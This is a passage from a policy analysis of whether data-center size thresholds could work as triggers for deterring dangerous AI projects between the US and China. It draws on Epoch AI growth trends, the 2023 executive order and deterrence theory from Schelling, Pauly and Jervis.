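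The rule also treats p as fixed, although each state's behavior depends on what it expects the other to do. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can invest in military power without its rival noticing. When the investment is fully visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. When the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to complete it before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. Arnold describes a similar spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack. A state that follows the rule may therefore make its own false alarms more harmful, since a rival that expects to be attacked anyway has a reason to strike first.

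#### A cheaper response

A state can also lower C_false by choosing a milder response. If a miss were 10,000 times as bad as spying on an innocent site, a 0.01 percent chance that the flag was right would justify spying. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a missile strike on an innocent site, a strike would require a chance above 9 percent. A flag with a precision of 2.5 percent would therefore justify spying but not a missile strike.

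MAIM's escalation ladder, which Hendrycks and Khoja defend, follows the same logic. The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies use lie detectors for screening at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, not to action against the employee. Under the same rule, a size flag would be a reason to investigate a data center, but the state would need other evidence before carrying out a threat of sabotage.

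## Estimating how long a threshold would stay above commercial growth

A threshold's precision falls as commercial sites grow past it, even if the number of dangerous projects stays the same. In September 2024, Colossus 1 became the first AI data center in Epoch AI's records to reach 100,000 H100e. Twenty-seven months later, at least 27 sites had passed that size. A state choosing a threshold therefore has to estimate how soon commercial sites will reach it.

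### How fast the record is growing

In a trend published in June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, when Colossus 1 launched. At that rate, capacity doubles about every seven months. Epoch AI identified the largest data center at each date in that period and fitted an exponential curve to the ten resulting observations. It then tested the effect of errors in the data by running 1,000 simulations that randomly altered the sizes and dates. Nine in ten gave growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling about every five to ten months.

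The record for IT power has grown more slowly. In September, Epoch AI fitted the same kind of curve to six records set since mid-2024 and found that the record grew 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months (90 percent confidence interval: 8 to 13 months). Three companies set all six records, and in two cases Amazon's New Carlisle campus broke its own record, so a change of plan at one company could alter the trend.

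Computing capacity grows faster than power because newer chips do more work per megawatt, about 40 percent more each year if both trends are right. A threshold set in megawatts would therefore last longer than one set in H100e, but the amount of computing it allowed would rise every year.

The computing trend has held up since June. Epoch AI's curve, extended to the end of November, gives about 1.45 million H100e, close to Epoch's estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2 at that time.

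### When the record would pass a threshold

If growth continues at the same rate, the time left depends only on the doubling time and on how far the threshold is above the current record:

months until overtaken = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current record)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings needed. For a threshold of 10 million H100e:

7 × log2(10 ÷ 1.475) ≈ 7 × 2.76 ≈ 19 months

For a threshold of 5 GW of IT power, with the record rounded to 1.25 GW:

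10 × log2(5 ÷ 1.25) = 10 × 2 = 20 months

If these trends continue from the end of November 2026, a commercial campus would pass each threshold around July 2028. The same campus could pass both, since a 5 GW site would have about 11 million H100e by then.

The range in the table comes from Epoch AI's simulations for computing capacity and its confidence interval for power. The last column gives the date when a site already under construction should pass the threshold.

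| Threshold | Months until overtaken | Range | First site in current plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million H100e | 3 | 2 to 4 | Late 2027 |
| 5 million H100e | 12 | 9 to 18 | None |
| 10 million H100e | 19 | 14 to 28 | None |
| 2 GW | 7 | 5 to 9 | May 2028 |
| 5 GW | 20 | 16 to 26 | None |

Raising the threshold gains little time, because each doubling adds only seven months. To last five years on this trend, a threshold would have to be about 560 million H100e, more than seventeen times the estimated world total in September 2026. A trigger that high would be useless, and a number that large is also a reason to doubt that the trend can continue for five years.

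### Why the plans fall short of the trend

The largest sites that companies are known to be building for 2028 are much smaller than the trends predict. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2.263 GW in May 2028, compared with about 4.2 GW on the power trend. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has the largest projected computing capacity, at 3.7 million H100e in January 2028, compared with about 5.3 million on the computing trend.

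Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI leaves out sites where construction has not started. The largest campuses have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a company could still start building a site that would hold the record in the second half of 2028. Companies may also expand existing sites beyond their published plans.

The gap could also be an early sign of slower growth. When Epoch AI fitted a curve to both past and planned power records, growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year from the point where the plans begin. At that rate, the record would double every 20 months, and a 5 GW threshold would last 40 months, until early 2030. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it depends on five projected sites.

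Epoch AI reviewed the known sites that might set records for computing capacity and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than the trend through 2028. The trend is therefore a reasonable upper estimate. Present plans give a lower one, although delays could put the record below it. A state that wanted to be confident that its threshold would avoid commercial sites would have to use the upper estimate.

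Ordinary commercial training may need sites of this size. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* describes a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that training a single leading model could require more than 4 GW by 2030. A developer might spread such a run across several campuses, but a run on a single campus would come close to the 5 GW threshold.

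### The 2023 executive order

The clearest example of a cluster-size threshold in law is President Biden's US executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report it, including its location and total computing power.

Until the secretary set a permanent definition, the rule covered machines that were in a single data center, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The networking condition helped distinguish a cluster that could work on one job from a building full of unrelated servers.

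At the H100's 8-bit speed, the computing condition converts to:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100e

The order did not specify the precision of the operations. The threshold would be about 101,000 H100s if companies counted 16-bit operations, and about 25,000 if they used Nvidia's higher figure for sparse 8-bit operations. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s in September 2024, which was almost exactly at the threshold by the 16-bit count and about four times the threshold by the 8-bit count.

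The order's threshold affected few companies at first. A forum post from the time, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, relayed an estimate from Twitter that only two companies had 50,000 H100s. This is weak evidence, and those companies may not have had all their chips in one place. Epoch AI's June 2026 data are better evidence for later dates. At least five American sites exceeded 50,500 H100e by the end of 2024, and at least 31 did by mid-June 2026. More have opened since. These figures treat each campus as one cluster, which the order would not necessarily have done.

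The order required the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). The proposal kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the networking condition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center. It also would have required companies to count operations "without sparsity". The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the department expected to update its technical parameters as technology advanced. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before most of the growth in the number of large sites.

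If the order had survived with the same figure, that growth would mainly have created more paperwork. A company above the threshold had to file a report, and the government could learn something useful from it even if the cluster was harmless. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which deals with the computation used to train a model, argues that a crude measure of risk should serve only as a first filter and should trigger provisional requirements that impose little burden. It adds that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. By that reasoning, 10^20 operations per second was a defensible threshold for a report but would have been far too low for a threat of sabotage.

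### A threshold that rises with the record

A state could avoid constantly revising the threshold by defining it relative to the largest commercial site. The EU's AI Act already uses a relative standard for AI models. *Training Compute Thresholds* explains that the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities, but this figure does not rise automatically.

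Between September 2024 and May 2026, the computing record rose at least eight times, at four campuses belonging to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A cluster threshold set at the existing record would have flagged a commercial site each time. Setting it 50 percent above the record would have reduced these false alarms to one clear case, when Colossus 1 doubled in size in February 2025, and one borderline case, when New Carlisle opened that June.

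Even with a margin, the rule flags whoever builds the largest site fastest. SpaceXAI's expansion in February 2025 showed that the company could obtain chips and power quickly, but it gave little evidence of whether the company was trying to dominate other states. A secret project could avoid a flag by staying somewhat smaller than the largest commercial campus. With a 50 percent margin, the threshold at the end of November 2026 would have been 2.2 million H100e, about eighteen times the estimated capacity of China's largest known site.

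The computing needed for a dangerous project is probably falling at the same time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a destabilizing project needs 1 million H100e today. At the slowest of these rates, it would need about 330,000 a year from now, while the threshold would have risen from 2.2 million to 7.3 million. The threshold would then allow a cluster 22 times as large as the project needed, or more than 400 times as large at the fastest rate.

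The example assumes that the cluster a project needs shrinks as fast as the training computation in Barnett's estimates, but finishing a project quickly could still require a big cluster. However, Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few, and that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. This is a reason to lower the threshold over time, so that it keeps covering projects as they need less computing. Commercial growth is a reason to raise it, but a higher threshold would miss more of these projects, while a lower one would cause more false alarms.

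A relative threshold is also hard to predict. A company planning a campus two years ahead would have to guess how large its competitors' sites would be by then, and a revised estimate of one American site could move the threshold for everyone. The state could instead publish a schedule that raises the threshold by a fixed factor each year, such as 3.3. After two years the threshold would be 11 times its starting level, but actual growth at the rates in Epoch AI's simulations could range from 5-fold to 26-fold. The threshold could therefore end up well below the largest commercial sites or far above them.

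### What could slow the growth

Money is the most visible limit on commercial growth. In June 2026, Epoch AI compared capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Since 2023, spending had grown about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

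Capital spending overtook operating cash flow roughly when expected. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of the year, against operating cash flow of $542.9 billion. Spending had never exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011. But the companies differ widely. 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that Amazon's operating cash flow fell $33.5 billion short of its investment in the third quarter, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over.

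Companies can keep building after the crossing if investors lend to them or buy new shares. Alphabet raised about $41 billion this way in the third quarter, and Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, notes that Meta still has more than $82 billion in cash and securities but that the wider boom now depends on capital markets. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta was still rising in the third quarter, when it totaled over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

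Even if investors became more cautious, the size of the largest site might keep rising for a while. A company whose budget was cut could cancel several campuses and put a larger share of its remaining money into one. The number of flagged sites would then grow more slowly, but the largest would still approach the threshold.

Electricity may limit the largest sites more directly. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports that a transmission fault disconnected more than 3 GW of data center load from PJM, the largest American grid operator, causing a voltage disturbance felt from Washington to Chicago. A 5 GW campus would concentrate more load than that at one site, so grid operators might refuse to connect it or require it to generate its own power. Local opposition is another constraint. Wixom, Michigan, for example, has kept its moratorium on data centers despite a developer's request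 to end it. But power limits affect some companies less than others. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* describes how xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought power online faster than the hyperscalers, which still cited a lack of capacity as their main constraint.

Chips could also run short. Intel said in the autumn that shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). A single campus with 10 million H100e would need about half as much computing capacity as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In China, where export controls restrict supply further, chips are likely to remain the main limit. A fixed threshold could therefore stay above Chinese commercial sites for years after American sites pass it.

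## Judging whether the threat would be believed

A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects the threatened response if it crosses the line and not otherwise. False alarms weaken both expectations, because they make the threatening state less likely to act and leave the rival unsure that holding back from dangerous research would protect it.

### The seven conditions

In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and uses them to test MAIM. The table applies them to a cluster-size trigger.

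| Condition | How a size trigger performs |
|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Poorly, if a dangerous project can run on a smaller cluster |
| The deterring state can monitor the red line | Fairly well for large sites, except near the threshold |
| The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly | Well for the number, less well for what the number is meant to prevent |
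| The deterring state's capability is credible | Large buildings are easy to damage, but a project may recover |
| The deterring state's will is credible | Doubtful when most flagged sites are commercial |
| The threatened harm outweighs the rival's gain | Only if the rival thinks the harm is likely and can avoid it by complying |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Depends on the rival rather than the trigger |

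A size trigger is attractive because it should be the easiest kind to monitor and communicate. But the two sides also have to agree on the measurement. The owner of a campus knows which chips are inside, while a foreign analyst has to guess. When Epoch AI's estimate for Alibaba's Zhangbei campus stood at 130,000 H100e, Alibaba could have believed that it was well below a threshold of 100,000. A company can therefore comply with the threshold while its rival believes it has crossed it.

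False alarms have little effect on the capability to carry out the threat. Abecassis doubts that capability for other reasons, noting that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. False alarms raise more serious problems for the will to carry out the threat and for the balance of harm and gain.

### The argument that a rival would discount the threat

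The argument against the threat's credibility has four premises:

1. Most of the sites that a size trigger flags are commercial.
2. Carrying out the threat would therefore usually mean attacking an important part of a rival's economy on weak evidence.
3. The rival knows this and doubts that the state would act.
4. Each site that crosses the line without a response makes the threat weaker the next time.

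At low thresholds, there is good evidence that most flagged sites are commercial. Companies own all 25 known American sites above 100,000 H100e. Commercial ownership does not prove that a site is harmless, but the argument only requires that the threatening state cannot tell whether it is, and a precision of a few percent would be enough. At 1 million H100e, only two sites are flagged, so the premise depends on what those two developers are doing.

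The claim about weak evidence applies to a state that acts on cluster size alone. A government with a spy inside the project would have a stronger case for attacking, and the spy's report would make its threat believable to its rival. Cluster size would then add little to the threat's credibility.

### Damage to data centers in the 2026 Iran war

Recent events in the Gulf give some idea of how an attack on a commercial data center affects civilians. At the start of March 2026, in the first days of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply of three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Fortune (2026) reported AWS's statement that drones had "directly struck" two of them in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain.

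AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual backup arrangements failed. This disrupted services including banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, although Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) notes that AWS did not confirm direct damage to its buildings.

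Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that the strikes caused permanent data loss in both Bahrain and the Emirates. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the zones in the Emirates. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, also described the Bahrain region as effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions.

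The strikes hit general cloud facilities, so disabling a giant AI campus could cause different harm. A training campus might hold little customer data, while one that runs a popular chatbot might serve far more people. But the strikes support the premise that attacking a commercial site would harm many people who have nothing to do with AI research.

Iran's strikes also show that a state will attack commercial data centers in some circumstances. Before the war, two AI policy researchers, Wildeford and Delaney, had argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the world regarded AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centers as unacceptable. But Iran was already fighting the United States when it struck, so its strikes are weak evidence about whether Washington or Beijing would start a conflict by attacking a site that was probably commercial.

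### How much doubt a threat can survive

Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state might also hold back because its rival can deter the attack. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China would have to consider this before disabling an American campus. Delaney also points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff.

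On the other hand, a rival does not have to be certain of an attack to be deterred. It has reason to give up a large campus when:

(chance of attack if it builds − chance of attack if it does not) × harm from an attack > value of the campus

Suppose a campus is worth $10 billion to a rival and an attack on it would do $50 billion of harm. The threat works only if building the campus raises the chance of an attack by more than 20 percentage points. If the rival expects the deterring state to attack one in ten flagged sites and no smaller ones, the expected harm is $5 billion, and the rival builds. A more cautious government might still hold back, and Abecassis observes that states are often averse to risk, which helps deterrence.

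The rival also has to judge how frightened the threatening state is. A state that thinks missing a real target would be fatal may attack on weak evidence, and a rival that knows this would take the threat seriously. So the premise that a rival would discount the threat is plausible in ordinary times but less reliable in a crisis, when the threatening state is also more likely to attack an innocent site.

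### Whether past inaction weakens a threat

Governments often fear that failing to carry out one threat will undermine the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this fear in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, by imagining that the United States let the Soviet Union take California. The Soviets would then have good reason to think they could have Texas too, and they might be surprised if the United States decided to fight for it.

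The evidence for reputation effects is disputed. Tingley and Walter write that leaders seem to care deeply about their reputations, but that empirical studies have given the theory mixed support at best. Some scholars argue that reputations for resolve do not form at all. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reject this and argue that past actions matter.

In *What American Credibility Myth?*, a plainer account of their work in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that skeptics dismiss reputation on the grounds that leaders in a crisis talk more about an opponent's capabilities and resolve than about its past behavior. This is weak evidence, since a leader's opinion of an opponent's resolve may come from what the opponent did before. A skeptic replied, also in War on the Rocks, that her study had tested a narrower theory, that failing to carry out one threat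 makes later threats ineffective. The argument against a size trigger depends on this narrower theory.

A size trigger would be an unusually favorable case for the theory, because reputations seem to carry over most easily between similar disputes with the same adversary. Suppose China had announced a threshold of 100,000 H100e in September 2024, when Colossus 1 reached that size. By the end of November 2026, at least 25 American sites would have crossed it, or about one a month. If China had done nothing each time, American officials would hardly have expected it to attack the next one.

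They might instead have concluded that China did not mind commercial sites and that its real red line was something other than size, rather than that China was weak. That conclusion would do little harm to the credibility of Chinese threats about Taiwan, but it would still defeat the trigger, because a dangerous project on a commercial campus would look from outside like the 25 sites that China had tolerated.

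Schelling compares this kind of erosion to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading, and no single step seems worth a punishment. A fixed cluster-size threshold is supposed to prevent this by making one step clearly different from the one before, but it does so only if the state responds when a site crosses it.

### What a rival gains by holding back

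Even a threat that everyone believes can fail if complying brings no safety. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling wrote that pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behavior. His example of a deterrent threat, "One more step and I shoot", works only with the implied assurance that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops.

The political scientist Reid Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) argues that scholars have paid too much attention to threats and too little to assurances. In the introduction to his book on the subject, *When Do Threats Work?*, he reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how they are counted. He attributes many failures to an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a state's threat more believable make its promise of restraint less so. A state that moves missiles closer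 to a rival's data centers shows that it is serious, but the rival may conclude that it will be attacked whatever it does.

A size trigger gives companies some assurance that they can avoid an attack by keeping their clusters below the threshold, provided the state leaves smaller clusters alone. That may be enough for Abecassis's broader aim.

It provides no assurance about dangerous research. If a commercial campus is already above the threshold and has a 20 percent chance of being attacked, that chance stays the same whether or not its owner starts an intelligence recursion that outsiders cannot detect. The difference in the formula above is zero, so the threat gives the owner no reason to hold back, however much harm an attack would do.

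Pauly describes the same problem in criminal law in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book. The death penalty may deter a first murder, but it does not deter further ones, because a murderer who already faces execution has almost nothing more to lose. A company that a rival already threatens for running an ordinary business is in a similar position.

#### Sites that already exist

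Schelling distinguishes deterrence from compellence, his term for a threat meant to make an opponent do something. "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, he writes, but "Go back" raises the question of how far. Compellence also needs a deadline, and its assurances are harder to believe, because the opponent has to give something up before learning whether the other side will keep its word.

A threat can be purely deterrent if its threshold is above every existing site. If China announced a threshold of 100,000 H100e now, the threat would be compellent for at least 25 American sites, because their owners would have to remove chips or split up their networks by a deadline. China would then have to check that they had. The commercial growth that produces false alarms can therefore also turn a deterrent threat into a compellent one, which is harder to make credible.

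#### A threshold that moves

Assurance also depends on the threshold staying fixed. A state may want to lower it as better algorithms let dangerous projects run on fewer chips. A company that kept its campus at 90,000 H100e to stay under the original threshold could then exceed the new one.

Pauly's account of the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941 shows how dangerous changing demands can be. President Roosevelt deliberately kept his oil policy uncertain and increased the pressure in stages. When Japan offered significant concessions in late August, he responded with two more conditions. When Japan was ready to concede again in November, the United States made ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and chose war.

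Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain a militaristic government's decisions, and the embargo was compellence rather than deterrence. But Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that both require assurances, and that an assurance is credible when the state making it has a reputation for restraint. A state that kept lowering its threshold would find it hard to build that reputation.

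The United States and China also have many other disputes. Pauly finds that threats often fail when a state attaches several demands to the same punishment, because conceding one demand does not avert the punishment. A Chinese company that kept its clusters small would still face American export controls on chips. If the company expected the US government to find other grounds for obstructing it, it would have less reason to stay below the threshold.

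### The threatening state's own sites

A state that announces a size threshold has to explain any of its own sites that exceed it. If Washington set the threshold at 100,000 H100e and said that its many larger campuses serve ordinary customers, Beijing could say the same about the VNET campus in Ulanqab. Washington would also be admitting that a site can exceed the threshold without being dangerous.

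China could announce a threshold of 1 million H100e more consistently, because it has no known site that large. American officials would probably see this as an attempt to slow the leading country, and would wonder whether China would keep the rule once its own companies caught up.

A red line can work despite a double standard. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, building a bomb crosses the line for every country except a few official nuclear-weapon states. But most countries accepted that distinction by signing the treaty, and the United States and China have no such agreement about clusters. Without one, either country would have to apply the threshold to itself to avoid the charge of hypocrisy. For the United States, that would mean giving up most of its largest data centers.

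### Whether an ambiguous line would work better

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. Besides the American policy on cyberattacks, they point to the law, where deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" still constrain behavior. They consider tax law, which relies more on exact rules, particularly fragile. They also expect rivals to clarify a vague line over time by talking to each other.

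As a military example, Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nothing would happen. Schelling similarly argues that a state known for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to may discourage opponents from looking for loopholes.

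These are good arguments against the view that MAIM needs a number, but they give less support to a trigger based on size. A Russian pilot may not know where the line is, but he knows that flying deeper into NATO airspace is more dangerous than turning back. Under a vague size rule, a company knows only that a bigger cluster is more dangerous. That would give it a reason to build smaller campuses, but not to avoid a recursion on the campuses it had.

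A state could instead say that it might attack large clusters it believed were doing dangerous research. This would give companies a reason to avoid such research if they expected the state to be able to tell which clusters were doing it. But the threat would no longer be a size trigger, because size would be only one piece of evidence.

The American policy on cyberattacks is also an awkward example for supporters of MAIM, because if its ambiguity discourages foreign governments from attacking the American power grid, it may discourage them from attacking American data centers too.

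### Gradual escalation and milder responses

Delaney adds that a state can communicate a red line by escalating slowly. China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show the United States what it objected to. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states can use early escalations to communicate when other methods have failed.

The owner of a commercial data center would find it hard to tell what an attack was meant to deter. If a cyberattack shuts down a campus used only to answer customers' questions, the owner can see that someone objects to the campus, but not whether the objection is to its size, its tenant or research the attacker wrongly believes is happening there. If the attack is covert, the owner may mistake it for an equipment failure and learn nothing. An open warning followed by a mild response would be more useful, because the owner could reply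 with evidence before anything worse happened.

A threat of a mild response is more believable than a threat of a strike, because the threatening state loses less if the flag is wrong. Delaney considers cyberattacks between rivals already normal, but missile strikes on civilian AI projects far outside accepted behavior. However, a rival may find a mild response easy to ignore. In the war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued at a slower pace.

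Spying is the most believable response, but it hardly works as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja say intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development. If a company expects to be spied on whether or not it crosses the threshold, the threat of spying gives it no reason to stay below it.

Economic pressure may be a better compromise. Schelling observes that landlords seldom throw tenants out by force and instead turn off the water and electricity, which is slower but less likely to start a fight. The United States could respond to a flagged Chinese site by cutting off its owner's remaining access to American chips and software. China would find this threat easy to believe because Washington already restricts chip exports, and a mistaken cutoff would be easier to correct than a mistaken bombing.

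It would be hard to convince China that the pressure would end. Pauly reports that between 2009 and 2019 the American sanctions office added twice as many people, companies, ships and aircraft to its lists as it removed. A Chinese company with an ordinary cloud business would also need a way to get off the list. If it could do so only by shrinking its campus, the measure would punish commercial growth as a strike would, though less severely.

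Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will slow American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that China then takes effective action, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down. These are personal judgments about threats in general. The last figure would probably be lower for a threat based only on cluster size, because the United States would be giving up ordinary commercial data centers and could not be sure that China would then leave the rest alone.

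## Judging what the trigger would make rivals and companies do

Companies threatened by a size trigger would build differently to stay out of danger, and a rival government would have to decide whether the threat was defensive or an attempt to hold it back. Most of the likely reactions would make a large site weaker evidence of a dangerous project than it is today.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma, meaning that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, even when nobody wants a conflict. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that a person can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain, by contrast, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their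 trade.

Jervis also quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Russia built one and Britain did not, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo therefore favored building, and Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

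A size trigger could start a similar cycle. A state announces the threat because it fears domination, but its rival sees the threat as a plan to attack its economy. The rival protects its data centers and builds more of them, which the first state takes as evidence that it was right to worry.

States react more strongly when they feel more vulnerable. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbors and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it had to respond to ambiguous signs. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenseless is in Austria's position, and may see a threat in a large cluster that a more secure government would ignore.

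Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI data centers meet the second condition poorly, because a campus that serves customers looks the same as one that threatens other states.

### Telling military and civilian uses apart

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe applied similar reasoning to dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. Nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, so they compared 24 weapons technologies on two scales. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how much monitoring an arms control agreement needs. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many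 unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few technical obstacles to an agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements are possible if monitoring protects other secrets |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements are possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: a "dead zone" where agreements almost always fail |

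A technology can move between these categories. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing their ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and space program, so the Americans wanted inspections. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch centers. American intelligence could then tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

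In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the "dead zone", where a technology's uses are hard to tell apart and it is highly integrated into the economy. Data centers fit there too, because the same buildings and chips serve every kind of work, and one campus may support banks, software companies and an AI laboratory.

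A size trigger deals with the dead zone differently from an arms control agreement because it involves no inspections. It exposes no secrets, but it gives up the evidence inspectors would collect. It also requires a finer distinction than military versus commercial, since a military cluster may not be part of a bid for dominance and a commercial one could host a recursion.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI systems recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or safety protocols. This might make AI weapons easier to identify, as silos did for missiles. But it would do little to expose a secret bid for dominance, because the organizers would have no reason to follow the rules.

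### How companies and governments would react

If ordinary companies respond to the trigger by shrinking their sites and dangerous projects don't, later flags become better evidence of a dangerous project. They become worse evidence if dangerous projects are quicker to shrink.

#### Building early

A threat that takes effect on a future date gives companies a reason to build before then, especially if it exempts existing sites. Barnett warns that governments expecting a global ban on advanced AI might stockpile computing power first. He is discussing an agreed ban, but a threat would create much the same incentive.

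The rush would make flags less informative, because ordinary companies and dangerous projects would both join it. In the earlier hypothetical case, one of 40 flagged sites hosts a dangerous project. If the rush raised the number of flagged sites to 60 but added no dangerous projects, precision would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 percent. The threatening state might also mistake the sudden construction for a sprint toward superintelligence.

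#### Splitting capacity among smaller sites

Companies could also divide their chips among sites below the threshold. If half of the 39 innocent sites do this and the dangerous project has a 90 percent chance of doing it, an average of 19.5 innocent sites and 0.1 dangerous ones remain above the threshold, so precision falls to about 0.5 percent. If instead each innocent site has a 90 percent chance of splitting and the dangerous project has a 50 percent chance, an average of 3.9 innocent sites and 0.5 dangerous ones remain, and precision rises to about 11 percent.

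Splitting could leave mostly training clusters above the threshold, because customers' questions are independent of one another and a company can answer them from many small sites, while a large training run is harder to divide. But a recursion made up of thousands of AI researchers might also be easy to divide, and its owner would have the most to lose from being flagged. Barnett adds that better distributed training methods could let a developer train a dangerous model on several clusters, each small enough to be permitted.

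Splitting would therefore probably make a flag better evidence of a giant training run but worse evidence of a recursion. If the threatening state then lowered its threshold, it would flag more ordinary sites and give companies a reason to split again.

#### Moving abroad

A company might move capacity to a country that the threatening state would hesitate to attack. Chinese and American companies already use data centers abroad, so a foreign site would not be suspicious in itself. Fewer sites in the rival's own territory would be flagged, but the threatening state would find it harder to learn who was using the sites abroad.

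Moving campuses abroad would make flags less informative and a mistake more serious, since an attack on a foreign campus would also be an attack on its host country. It also would not guarantee safety, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed.

#### Fortifying

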